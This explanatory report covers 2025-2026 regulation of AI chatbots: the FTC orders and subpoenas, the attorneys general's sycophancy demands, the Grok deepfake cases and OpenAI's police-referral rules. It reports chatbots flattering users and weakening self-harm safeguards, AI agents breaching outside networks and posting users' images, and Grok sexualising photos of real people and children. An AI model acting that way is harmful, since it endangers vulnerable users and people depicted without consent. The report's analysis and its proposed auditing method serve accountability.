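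Much better evidence about the parental controls came from a lawsuit. New Mexico's attorney general, who was suing Meta over child safety on its platforms, had obtained internal messages that became public on 26 January 2026. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that generative AI managers had refused, saying it was Mark Zuckerberg's decision (Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*). A Reuters report carried by LexisNexis dates the exchange to March 2024. Zuckerberg also approved minors' access to companion chatbots that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

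Meta accused New Mexico of "cherry picking" and said the same documents showed that Zuckerberg had directed that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. He may have done so, but that would not contradict the message about parental controls.

In October 2025 Meta announced much the same safeguard it had rejected about 19 months earlier. Outside pressure very probably changed the decision, but the messages do not show which pressure. By 17 October Meta was facing New Mexico's lawsuit, the Senate inquiry, the attorneys general and an FTC order, and OpenAI had launched its own parental controls 18 days earlier.

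The January pause looks more like a response to the New Mexico case. Meta disclosed it on a Friday shortly before the trial, in an update to its October post (Oreskovic, 2026, *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*). The damaging messages became public the next Monday. In their post, Mosseri and Wang said that Meta wanted to concentrate on building better characters. This explains the new version but not why teenagers had to lose the old one first, and companies do not usually give up use of a product without some other reason. The approaching trial was probably a contributing cause, but Meta may also have been following a competitor, Character.AI, which had already announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors.

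The pause did not cover the Meta AI assistant, which teenagers could still use. The rules that Reuters exposed had applied to both the assistant and the characters.

### What the FTC asked seven companies

The FTC voted unanimously to issue the 6(b) orders of September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Reuters report was only one reason for the orders. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) reports that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of companion chatbots and children's mental health.

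The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines an AI companion broadly enough to include general-purpose chatbots. The definition covers any program that uses generative AI and can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, educational advice or entertainment. Most of the questions cover the period since January 2022, and a company official must swear to the answers.

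On testing, the FTC asked for every assessment of possible harm before and after release, including the measures and thresholds each company used and the job title of whoever approved the launch. It also asked each company to list every safeguard it had considered and explain why it hadn't adopted any it left out. The answers could help show whether enforcement caused a company to add a safeguard, since they would reveal what it had already considered. A truthful answer from Meta would have had to include the parental controls it rejected in 2024.

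The FTC also required each company to state its monthly revenue and profit from each chatbot, with revenue broken down by users' age group. Each company had to explain any link it had drawn between revenue and how much people used the chatbot, and to produce its plans for making conversations longer or more frequent, including investor presentations. The FTC also asked for the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of the minutes users spent with the chatbot each day. The 95th percentile can reveal a small group of people who talk to a chatbot for hours, which an average can hide.

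The companies had to describe the age-assurance methods they used and those they had rejected. They also had to say what happens when a user registered as an adult writes something that suggests they are a minor. Finally, each company had to explain how it had decided whether to allow sexual conversations with minors.

If the FTC published the companies' answers, they would settle many of the disputes over why companies changed their chatbots. But the FTC promised to report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or without naming the company, and it appears not to have published a report from the study by late 2026. That is not unusually slow, since the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. New Mexico's lawsuit made Meta's refusal of parental controls public less than two years after it happened,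 whereas the 6(b) study may never disclose such a decision with the company named.

The orders could still have affected the companies while they were preparing their answers. Meta announced its parental controls 36 days after the FTC acted, within the 45 days allowed for a reply. A company would rather report that it is building a safeguard than that it has refused to build one. The timing fits this explanation, but also several others. In the FTC announcement, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also gave the companies a reason not to expect harsh treatment when he paired protecting children with keeping the United States a "global leader" in the industry.

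### The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible breaches of consumer-protection law. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Unlike the 6(b) study, this kind of investigation can lead to a lawsuit.

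The FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas on 14 October. An agency spokesperson confirmed this to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026) but would not discuss the contents. The known details come from one unnamed person, who told Curi (*Scoop*, 2026) that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The person also said the FTC plans to make senior executives testify.

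The requests combine two concerns. Those for marketing materials and privacy policies fit an ordinary deception case, in which the FTC compares what a company told consumers with what it did. Those about security incidents follow a series of disclosures about AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. Some of these agents had broken into other organisations' networks. An organisation whose network was breached has a serious complaint, but it may not be a consumer of the AI company's products.

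Some incidents belong to both groups. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites at least 53 times, according to Deutscher (2026), *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*. The agents had taken the images from training data, which included material people had given ChatGPT. Because those users are consumers, the FTC could argue that the exposure injured them or that OpenAI had misled them about their privacy.

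None of the reported demands specifically concerns teenagers, suicidal users or sycophancy. The marketing request could cover claims that a chatbot is safe for children, but the investigation could also end in an order on security and privacy that does not change how the chatbot talks to users. Still, unlike the 6(b) study, the investigation could lead directly to a binding order or settlement. FTC settlements often bind companies for 20 years, and some require regular outside assessments.

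The investigation may also complicate outside testing. Deutscher reports that the FTC was expected to examine METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had helped OpenAI and Anthropic look into incidents involving their agents. Subpoenaing METR's files could expose facts that the companies left out. But companies may become less willing to give outside testers access if they expect their notes to reach an enforcement agency.

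### Sixteen demands from 42 attorneys general

In August 2025 the attorneys general had mostly asked for better policies towards children. On 9 December, 42 of them sent 13 addressees a far more detailed letter about sycophantic and "delusional" replies. Four were large technology companies (Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta), four were AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity AI), and five were tied to companion chatbots (Character Technologies, Nomi AI, Chai AI, Replika and Luka, which makes Replika).

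The Attorneys General (2025) cited five incidents in which six people died, including Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine and Suzanne Adams. They partly blamed training that rewards replies people rate highly, because people often prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that is true. They made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026.

| | Demand | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
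| 1 | Policies on sycophantic and delusional replies, with training for the people who rate replies | Investigators |
| 2 | Safety tests before release | Investigators; the public if the company publishes them |
| 3 | Procedures for recalling a chatbot that the company cannot make safe | Anyone, once the company uses them |
| 4 | A permanent warning on the screen where users type | Anyone |
| 5 | Policies against manipulative design | Investigators; outside testers in part |
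| 6 | Decisions about safety kept separate from revenue | Investigators |
| 7 | Named executives responsible for safety; staff performance measures tied to it | Investigators; the public for the names |
| 8 | Third-party audits, child-safety assessments and outside testing before release | Regulators and the testers |
| 9 | A public log of incidents, response times, fixes and complaint statistics | Anyone |
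| 10 | Notices to users who received harmful replies | Those users |
| 11 | Public reports on training data and where a model may be biased or sycophantic | Anyone |
| 12 | Publication of safety results before launch | Anyone |
| 13 | Complaint channels, and protection for staff who raise concerns | Users and staff |
| 14 | No replies to child accounts that encourage grooming, drugs, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents | Outside testers |
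| 15 | A published rule on when to alert parents, police or mental-health professionals | Anyone |
| 16 | Conversations suited to the user's age | Outside testers |

The eighth demand would give outsiders the most power. State and federal regulators could see third-party audits, though the demand includes no explicit right to publish them. Under a separate provision, academics and civil-society groups could test a system before its release and publish their findings without the company's approval or fear of retaliation. Such testing would fix a weakness in most of the evidence about chatbots, which comes either from the company or from outsiders who can test a product only after the public is using it. The letter left open who would choose and pay the auditors.

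For recalls, the attorneys general pointed to a checklist for physical goods, whose maker has to find the buyers and persuade them to return the product. A chatbot company can restore an earlier model on its own servers, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Deciding when a fault is bad enough to justify a recall is harder, especially if many users like the faulty version. Under demands 9 and 10, the company would also have to tell people what had gone wrong, rather than quietly restoring the earlier model.

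A permanent warning may help companies more than users. Common Sense Media's testers stopped noticing Character.AI's disclaimer during their tests. At the New Mexico trial, Meta's lawyer cited the company's warnings in its defence, telling the jury, "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone" (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026)). The jury still found that Meta had violated consumer-protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026), but another jury might give a prominent warning more weight.

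A company can name a responsible executive with almost no effort. Tying staff performance measures to safety could be much harder, because it would change what employees gain from a feature that increases use. Outsiders could confirm the executive's name, but they would have to trust the company's word on how it measures staff performance.

### What an audit for sycophancy would have to measure

The attorneys general use definitions that would not work in an audit. They describe sycophancy as a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", but an auditor can observe only the chatbot's replies. They define a delusional reply as one that is false or likely to mislead, including any in which the chatbot seems human. A wrong date would count, and so would a fictional character who says "I". No chatbot could pass, and the company would have to send out notices constantly.

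A workable test would measure how much a user's opinion changes the answer. The auditor asks the same factual questions twice, once neutrally and once after the user has stated a mistaken belief. If *w₀* is the share of wrong answers to the neutral questions and *w₁* the share after the mistaken belief, then sycophancy is:

S = w₁ − w₀

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gets 8% of neutral questions wrong and 30% of questions where the user states a wrong opinion. The 8% is ordinary error, and the other 22 percentage points are the effect of the user's opinion. The auditor also has to run the test with users who are right, because a chatbot that contradicts everyone would score very well if all the users were wrong.

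Factual answers are easier to audit, but the deaths in the letter involved despair, love and paranoia, where there is often no correct answer to check a reply against. Two replies can both be kind to a frightened user while only one agrees that his mother is spying on him. Auditors would need written standards and several clinicians to rate each reply, and the clinicians would still disagree, as OpenAI's did on roughly a quarter of answers.

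The audit would also have to include long conversations. GPT-4o would have passed an audit that used only single questions, because its safeguards on self-harm weakened over several exchanges. The auditor should test the product that people use, with its memory, voice mode and system instructions, and repeat the test after major updates.

Detecting rare failures requires very large samples. If an auditor runs *n* independent conversations and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, this upper limit is 0.3%. Failures at that rate would affect about 4,000 of the roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week who may be planning or intending suicide. An auditor could narrow the uncertainty by examining real conversations in the company's records, but this would require strong privacy protection.

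### Answers and changes by the companies

The attorneys general asked companies to email their replies to four named officials and to meet with the Pennsylvania and New Jersey offices, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). A company could agree, refuse or bargain without the public finding out. Replika had responded to the August letter with a comment to 404 Media (2025), but that comment was not a commitment to regulators. Where a company kept its answer private, outsiders can only compare the demands with its public actions.

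OpenAI at least partly met several demands, mostly before it received them. It had published a system card for GPT-5 in August 2025, launched parental alerts in September and promised tests for emotional reliance in October. ChatGPT already displayed a notice that it could make mistakes. The notice appeared in the place where the attorneys general wanted their warning, but it did not mention emotional harm. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction four days after the January deadline, but it had announced that plan the previous September.

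Meta's pause came one week after the deadline and partly met the demand for age-appropriate conversations, but the New Mexico trial is a more likely cause, for the reasons above. In February 2026, OpenAI promised alerts to an adult user's trusted contact. This was also close to what the attorneys general wanted, but the lawsuits over adult deaths were pushing the company in the same direction.

The demands that would have committed the companies most were to publish incident logs, notify affected users and let outside testers publish freely. OpenAI's main safety announcements of 2026 were instead about age prediction, notes on earlier signs of danger and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. These safeguards may protect users, but OpenAI still controls the evidence on how well they work.

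### Leverage over OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, had unusual power over OpenAI because each could have gone to court to stop its planned restructuring. A nonprofit controlled the business that sold ChatGPT, and in 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. State attorneys general supervise charities to make sure their assets serve their charitable purpose. Both had jurisdiction because OpenAI was headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware.

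Although this power had nothing to do with chatbots, Bonta and Jennings used it to raise chatbot safety with OpenAI. In September 2025 they wrote to the company about the deaths linked to ChatGPT and made clear that safety would be part of their review. Later that month OpenAI said that the two officials had helped inform its approach to parental controls. OpenAI had an interest in pleasing them, which makes its statement less reliable as evidence but also makes it more plausible that they influenced the company.

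They let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October, with conditions. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can require further precautions or stop a model's release, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. In its agreement with California, OpenAI also promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others.

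The rule for directors is a firmer version of a request 42 attorneys general made six weeks later, that companies separate safety decisions from revenue. OpenAI accepted the rule because it needed something in return. But the conditions mostly concern who makes decisions rather than what ChatGPT should say to a suicidal user. A committee that can halt a launch may never do so over sycophancy. Officials also couldn't repeat this with Meta, because it has no charity whose assets they could protect.

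### Publicity or notice

It is reasonable to be sceptical of the letters, because attorneys general are usually elected politicians and signing a letter about protecting children takes almost no effort. Senator Ed Markey asked Meta in September 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, but Markey (2025) says the company disregarded the request and ignored his question about research on young users. The internal messages of March 2024 support his account, since they show Meta rejecting even parental controls about six months after his letter.

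The December letter also came during a political fight over whether the federal government should override state AI laws. The attorneys general wrote it two days before President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to do so, although Inside Investigator presented the letter as a response to that order. They had been opposing similar plans in Congress, and a letter with 42 signatures was a convenient way to show that the states were still active.

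The case for the letters depends on the legal consequences of ignoring them. In many failure-to-warn cases, the plaintiff must show that the company knew, or should have known, of the danger. Punitive damages usually require more than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a risk. Penalties under some state consumer-protection laws also depend on whether a violation was wilful. A letter that lists deaths, describes how training can cause sycophancy and gives a deadline makes it much harder for a company to claim later that it did not know of the danger. A court might admit the letter to show that the company was warned, even if not to prove that the accusations are true.

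The attorneys general seem to have written their letters with this in mind. In August 2025 they warned the companies that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it". In December they listed the kinds of law the companies might be breaking, from consumer protection to criminal bans on encouraging suicide. The law firm Fox Rothschild treated the December letter as a warning that even businesses that only use another company's chatbot could be liable.

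A warning letter is useful as evidence of notice mainly for harm that happens after it arrives, so it adds little to the claims over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who died before the letters were sent. Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies also had earlier warnings from their own staff, tests or users. An internal message showing that a company rejected a safeguard is more damaging than a letter from an official. The letters probably matter more for smaller companies such as Chai AI or Nomi AI, which might otherwise argue that they had not understood the risk.

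## Grok's sexualised images before regulators in many countries, 2026

In January 2026, authorities on four continents acted because Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was turning ordinary photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. Anyone could ask for one, even of a person who had never used Grok.

The product and the failure were the same in every country, so this episode comes closer than any other to a controlled comparison of legal instruments. It is still a poor experiment because the authorities acted at almost the same time and the company made most of its changes for all users at once.

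### What the image editing allowed

The fullest account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses. It describes three ways of using Grok. People could tag the @Grok account under a post on X, Musk's social network, and get a public reply. They could open a chat window inside X. They could also use Grok's own app or website, where results stayed private unless the user shared a link.

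Users could edit pictures through the @Grok account from about April 2025. In July xAI introduced a model that kept a person's face closer to the original. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those others had posted. Within days, users were asking Grok to show women and children in underwear, bikinis and sexual poses, and it often produced the images.

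xAI and X Corp., which runs X, told the commissioner that they learned of this on 28 December and began searching for such images the same day. They had no process for checking whether the people depicted had consented, and they argued that users bore the primary responsibility. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

Both xAI and X Corp. had written risk assessments. xAI's privacy assessment mentioned sexual exploitation and blackmail but rated the danger as low, and it did not examine the public @Grok account separately. X Corp. did not extend its own assessment to the new image model until March 2026. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X's three annual risk reports to the EU never mentioned Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material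 as a "low risk item". In Snapchat's case, the UK's data-protection authority had closed its investigation once the company produced an adequate assessment. Grok's case shows that such an assessment offers little protection unless someone tests its claims against the product.

### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, made the most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualised images Grok generated. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days from 29 December, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. CCDH used AI software to help classify the sample and counted 12,995 images as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 65% of the sample, which scales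 up to about 3 million images.

CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the sexualised images appeared to show children. That figure is based on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could have shifted it to anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle describes this as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which is too strong because 23,000 is a central estimate and whether a given image is illegal depends on the country and on what the image shows.

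The figure of 3 million has a sampling error of only about 1% either way. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more, and so does the choice of what to sample. CCDH sampled from everything Grok generated, so some of the pictures may show invented people or adults who had agreed.

The *New York Times* counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women on X in nine days, The Decoder reports. That is about 200,000 a day, compared with CCDH's figure of 273,000, which also includes images of men and children. The two figures are close enough that a large error in either is unlikely.

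A third study is more useful for judging the company's response because it covers two periods. The European nonprofit AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. It analysed over 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing. The share had fallen to nearly 10% on 13 and 14 January.

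### What the companies changed in January

X's first public response was to warn users. At the start of January, its Safety account said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported.

According to the companies' submissions in Canada, xAI introduced the first technical limits on 8 January, 11 days after the companies learned of the problem. It stopped the @Grok account from answering requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people and let only paying subscribers generate images through that account. On 14 January it extended the refusals to the chat window in X and to Grok's own app and website. X also promised geographic blocks to stop Grok from "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over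 Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026).

Limiting image requests to subscribers reduced the number of images and linked each request to a payment. It cost the company little, because it also gave people a reason to subscribe. The British prime minister's office objected that X had turned making unlawful images into a premium service.

The table lists these changes alongside the official acts. The last column shows the number of days from each act to the next change that the companies dated, whether or not the act caused that change.

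| Date in 2026 | Official act | Legal ground | Next dated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry demands a report within 72 hours | Duties that platforms must meet to keep their immunity for users' posts | 6 days (first limits) |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, demands an explanation by 9 January | Online Safety Act | 3 days (first limits) |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | Rules on prohibited online content | 4 days (wider refusals) |
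| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | Communications law on obscene content | 3 days (wider refusals) |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | Online Safety Act | 2 days (wider refusals) |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner opens an investigation | Consent and appropriate use of personal data | 1 day (stricter rules for X's safety staff) |
| 16 January | California's attorney general sends a cease-and-desist letter | State laws on deepfake pornography, child abuse images and unfair competition | 6 days (further staff rules) |
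| 20 January | Three Brazilian authorities tell the companies to stop the images | Data-protection, consumer and child-protection law | 2 days (further staff rules) |
| 23 January | 35 US attorneys general write to xAI | Laws on intimate images and child abuse material | None dated |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | Digital Services Act | None dated |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court issues an injunction | Privacy, data-protection, criminal and civil law, as the claimants pleaded them | None dated |

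### How far the authorities explain those changes

Most of the formal proceedings began after xAI had made both main changes. Action by Canada, California, Brazil, the 35 attorneys general and the European Commission could therefore have caused the changes only if xAI expected it.

The timing of the first limits best matches Ofcom's message of 5 January, since they came the day before Ofcom's deadline. But India had written three days earlier, Malaysia's regulator had also sent a notice, and newspapers around the world were covering the story. Demand may also have been falling already. Peryton Intelligence, a company that tracks online hate, found that requests peaked on 2 January at 199,612. Falling demand, rather than the limits, could therefore explain some of the fall in AI Forensics' figures.

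The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia came after the first limits but may have contributed to the wider refusals of 14 January. Ofcom opened its formal investigation in the same three days as the blocks, so it is impossible to tell from the dates how much each contributed. People in both countries could still reach Grok, so the blocks probably worked mainly as bargaining power, by threatening the loss of a market as Italy's blocks of Replika and ChatGPT had. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, both after assurances from the company.

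The Grok case has no unaffected comparison group like the one Italy's neighbours provided during the ChatGPT block. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that Grok's refusals applied to all users, which would include those in countries that took no action. Only the geographic blocks that X promised could have produced differences between countries.

### Which limits held

The limits on the public @Grok account were the most effective. AI Forensics' figures suggest this, and when Reuters tested Grok later in January, it found that the account was no longer producing sexualised images in such large numbers.

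The Grok chatbot itself still made sexualised images. Nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions. Grok produced them for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) near the end of the month. With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeats Reuters' finding that Grok made such images even when the user said that the person had not consented.

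Reuters also gave the prompts to rival chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, which refused. This suggests that better safeguards were technically possible. Understaffing may partly explain why Grok lacked them. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

These results conflict with xAI's statement that it had extended the refusals to its own app and website on 14 January. Engadget also reported after that date that the app was still producing images that undressed real people. Either the refusals did not work there or they covered less than xAI suggested.

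The companies were also slow to remove existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. That was a week after the first limits and 18 days after the companies began their searches.

In June, *Wired* still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). *Wired* examined images hosted on the site, so its findings do not show how often Grok still complied with new requests.

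X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner in March that, by its own measure, its actions had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but it did not give the starting number. If that number was anywhere near the January estimates, half would still be a very large number of images. xAI supplied no figures for its own app and website, where the limits had been weakest in the tests.

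### The Amsterdam injunction

Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that combats online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). It used summary proceedings, in which a judge can order urgent measures before a full trial. The hearing was on 12 March, and the ruling came two weeks later.

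At the hearing, xAI's lawyers argued that the company could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. They pointed to the January safeguards, including the restriction to paying subscribers, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). Offlimits responded by showing the court that Grok could still turn pictures of clothed women into topless ones and create nude images of children, according to IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes*. The judge doubted that the company's efforts had gone far enough.

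The injunction prohibits Grok from digitally undressing people who live in the Netherlands unless they explicitly consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while Grok breaches the order. Both companies had to tell Offlimits in writing how they had complied, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Whether the order applies depends on where the victim lives. X's promised geographic blocks depend on where the user is, so they would not stop a user in Texas from digitally undressing a woman in Utrecht. Offlimits (2026) argues that because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live, the company can obey only by withdrawing the feature worldwide. The argument is persuasive as a practical matter, though it comes from the winning side and the court formally protected only Dutch residents. The deepfakes that *Wired*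 found in June suggest that the order did not end the problem worldwide, but they don't show a breach, since the people Clubic describes may all live outside the Netherlands.

The order is quick and specific, but its penalty of €100,000 a day stops at €10 million. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports that this limit applies separately to each of three companies, which would make the total €30 million. A company that ignored the order from the start would reach its limit after 100 days, in early July, and Offlimits would then have to return to court to seek further penalties.

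### Canada's recommendations

Canada's commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, published his findings after about five months. He had no power to fine the companies or give them orders. He found that both companies had broken the law by using people's images without consent and for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate. He also called their response slow because they had taken more than ten days to add technical limits.

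The main recommendation from Canada's privacy commissioner was that the companies behind Grok suspend its image tool until they could prove their safeguards worked. They refused, saying a suspension was not warranted. "I can't force them to do it," the commissioner said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

The companies did accept the other recommendations. An independent auditor will test the safeguards on all three versions of Grok every year until the problem is fully resolved, and the results must include statistics on how well the safeguards work. The companies will also report to the commissioner every quarter, with evidence. The US attorneys general had only asked for outside audits in their December letter, whereas here the companies have committed to them with a specific regulator. But the commissioner cannot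 punish the companies for breaking this commitment, and the audits go to him and need not be published.

The investigation may also have prompted new limits. In reply to the preliminary findings, xAI said it had improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and of pictures of minors, and had barred non-paying users from making images or videos in the main image section of its own app and website. The company did not date these steps, and it was fighting the Dutch case in the same months, so either proceeding could have led to them.

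In the UK, Ofcom could act before opening a formal case and may have sped up the first limits. The Dutch court issued a binding ban 88 days after the companies discovered the problem. The Canadian commissioner had the weakest powers of the three but obtained the only published, dated account of the companies' actions, as well as a promise of repeated testing.

### The British and European cases in late 2026

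Ofcom's investigation was still open when the regulator updated its case page on 14 October. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom decided in February that it could not investigate xAI because the Online Safety Act does not cover every kind of chatbot. The investigation therefore covers X but not Grok's own app and website, where the January limits were weakest.

In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says they found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X. When Ofcom raised this, X immediately changed its system to fix the fault. The link between pressure and change is unusually clear here, but Ofcom notes that the fault was not directly related to the Grok reports that had led to the investigation.

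Ofcom then dropped its assessment of X's duties to children, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content. Before deciding that X has broken the law, it must publish a provisional notice and let the company reply. It had not published one by mid-October, nine months after opening the case. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that the UK's data-protection authority is running a separate inquiry.

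The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) also cites a duty to submit a special risk report before launching such a feature. Vergnolle's finding that X's annual reports omitted Grok would support a case on that ground. She argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. In early December the case was still undecided, and the US government was pressing European officials to enforce the law less strictly.

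Irish authorities are involved because X's European company is in Ireland. The country's media regulator is helping the Commission, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*, and its data-protection authority opened an inquiry into the images in February. In September the media regulator began another investigation of X, which Molloy (2026) announced in *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code*, but it concerns age checks, not the Grok images.

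Meanwhile, the EU banned AI "nudification" tools, and the ban took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that more law is the answer when the Commission has not finished enforcing existing law. But the ban fills a gap in the Digital Services Act, which requires the Commission to show that a large platform managed its risks badly. The ban applies to the AI tool itself, which could include a separate app like Grok's.

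### Private suits and the cost to investors

In the United States, Baltimore went further than the states' letters and sued xAI, X and SpaceX under consumer-protection law on 24 March. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, owned the other two by then. The city accused the companies of deceptive practices and sought penalties, restitution and court-ordered changes to the product's design, according to Particle.news' *Dutch Court Orders Grok to Halt Nonconsensual Nude Images*.

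Private plaintiffs are also suing xAI. Vergnolle links to an amended complaint alleging that the company left out "industry-standard guardrails", and to a suit reported in September that accuses it of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. The first allegation resembles the design claims against Character.AI and OpenAI, and rival chatbots' refusals in Reuters' tests would help prove that a safer design was available. These plaintiffs may also find causation easier to prove than the bereaved families do, because the injury is the image itself, which Grok produced.

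SpaceX had to estimate the legal risks connected with Grok when it prepared to sell shares. In its filing, it put them at more than €460 million, Clubic reported in June. That is at least 15 times the maximum total of the Dutch daily penalties, even if the limit applies to each of the three companies.

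## Threats of violence and the duty to tell the police, 2026

Grok harmed people who had never used it, because its users could upload anyone's photograph. OpenAI was accused of a graver harm to non-users in 2026, when bereaved families and the province of British Columbia sued it over mass shootings by people who had talked to ChatGPT, and Florida opened a criminal inquiry. Much of the dispute is about whether the law requires a company to tell the police when it finds signs of planned violence in private conversations.

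### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then opened fire at the local secondary school. She killed eight people in all, including five children aged 11 to 13, and wounded 27 others, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). She then killed herself.

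In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI closed the account instead. The shooter opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after her name became public.

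1News (2026) reported that OpenAI's threshold for a police referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning. Requiring imminent risk excludes many cases, because someone who describes violence for several days may be writing fiction, venting or planning, and even a real planner may be months away from acting.

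### Canada's summons and the new referral rules

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa without a court order to explain that threshold (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). Ministers left the 24 February meeting disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", and the justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

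Two days later, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy replied in a letter. O'Leary (2026) wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without stating the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental-health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary added that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have told police about the account it closed in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its software.

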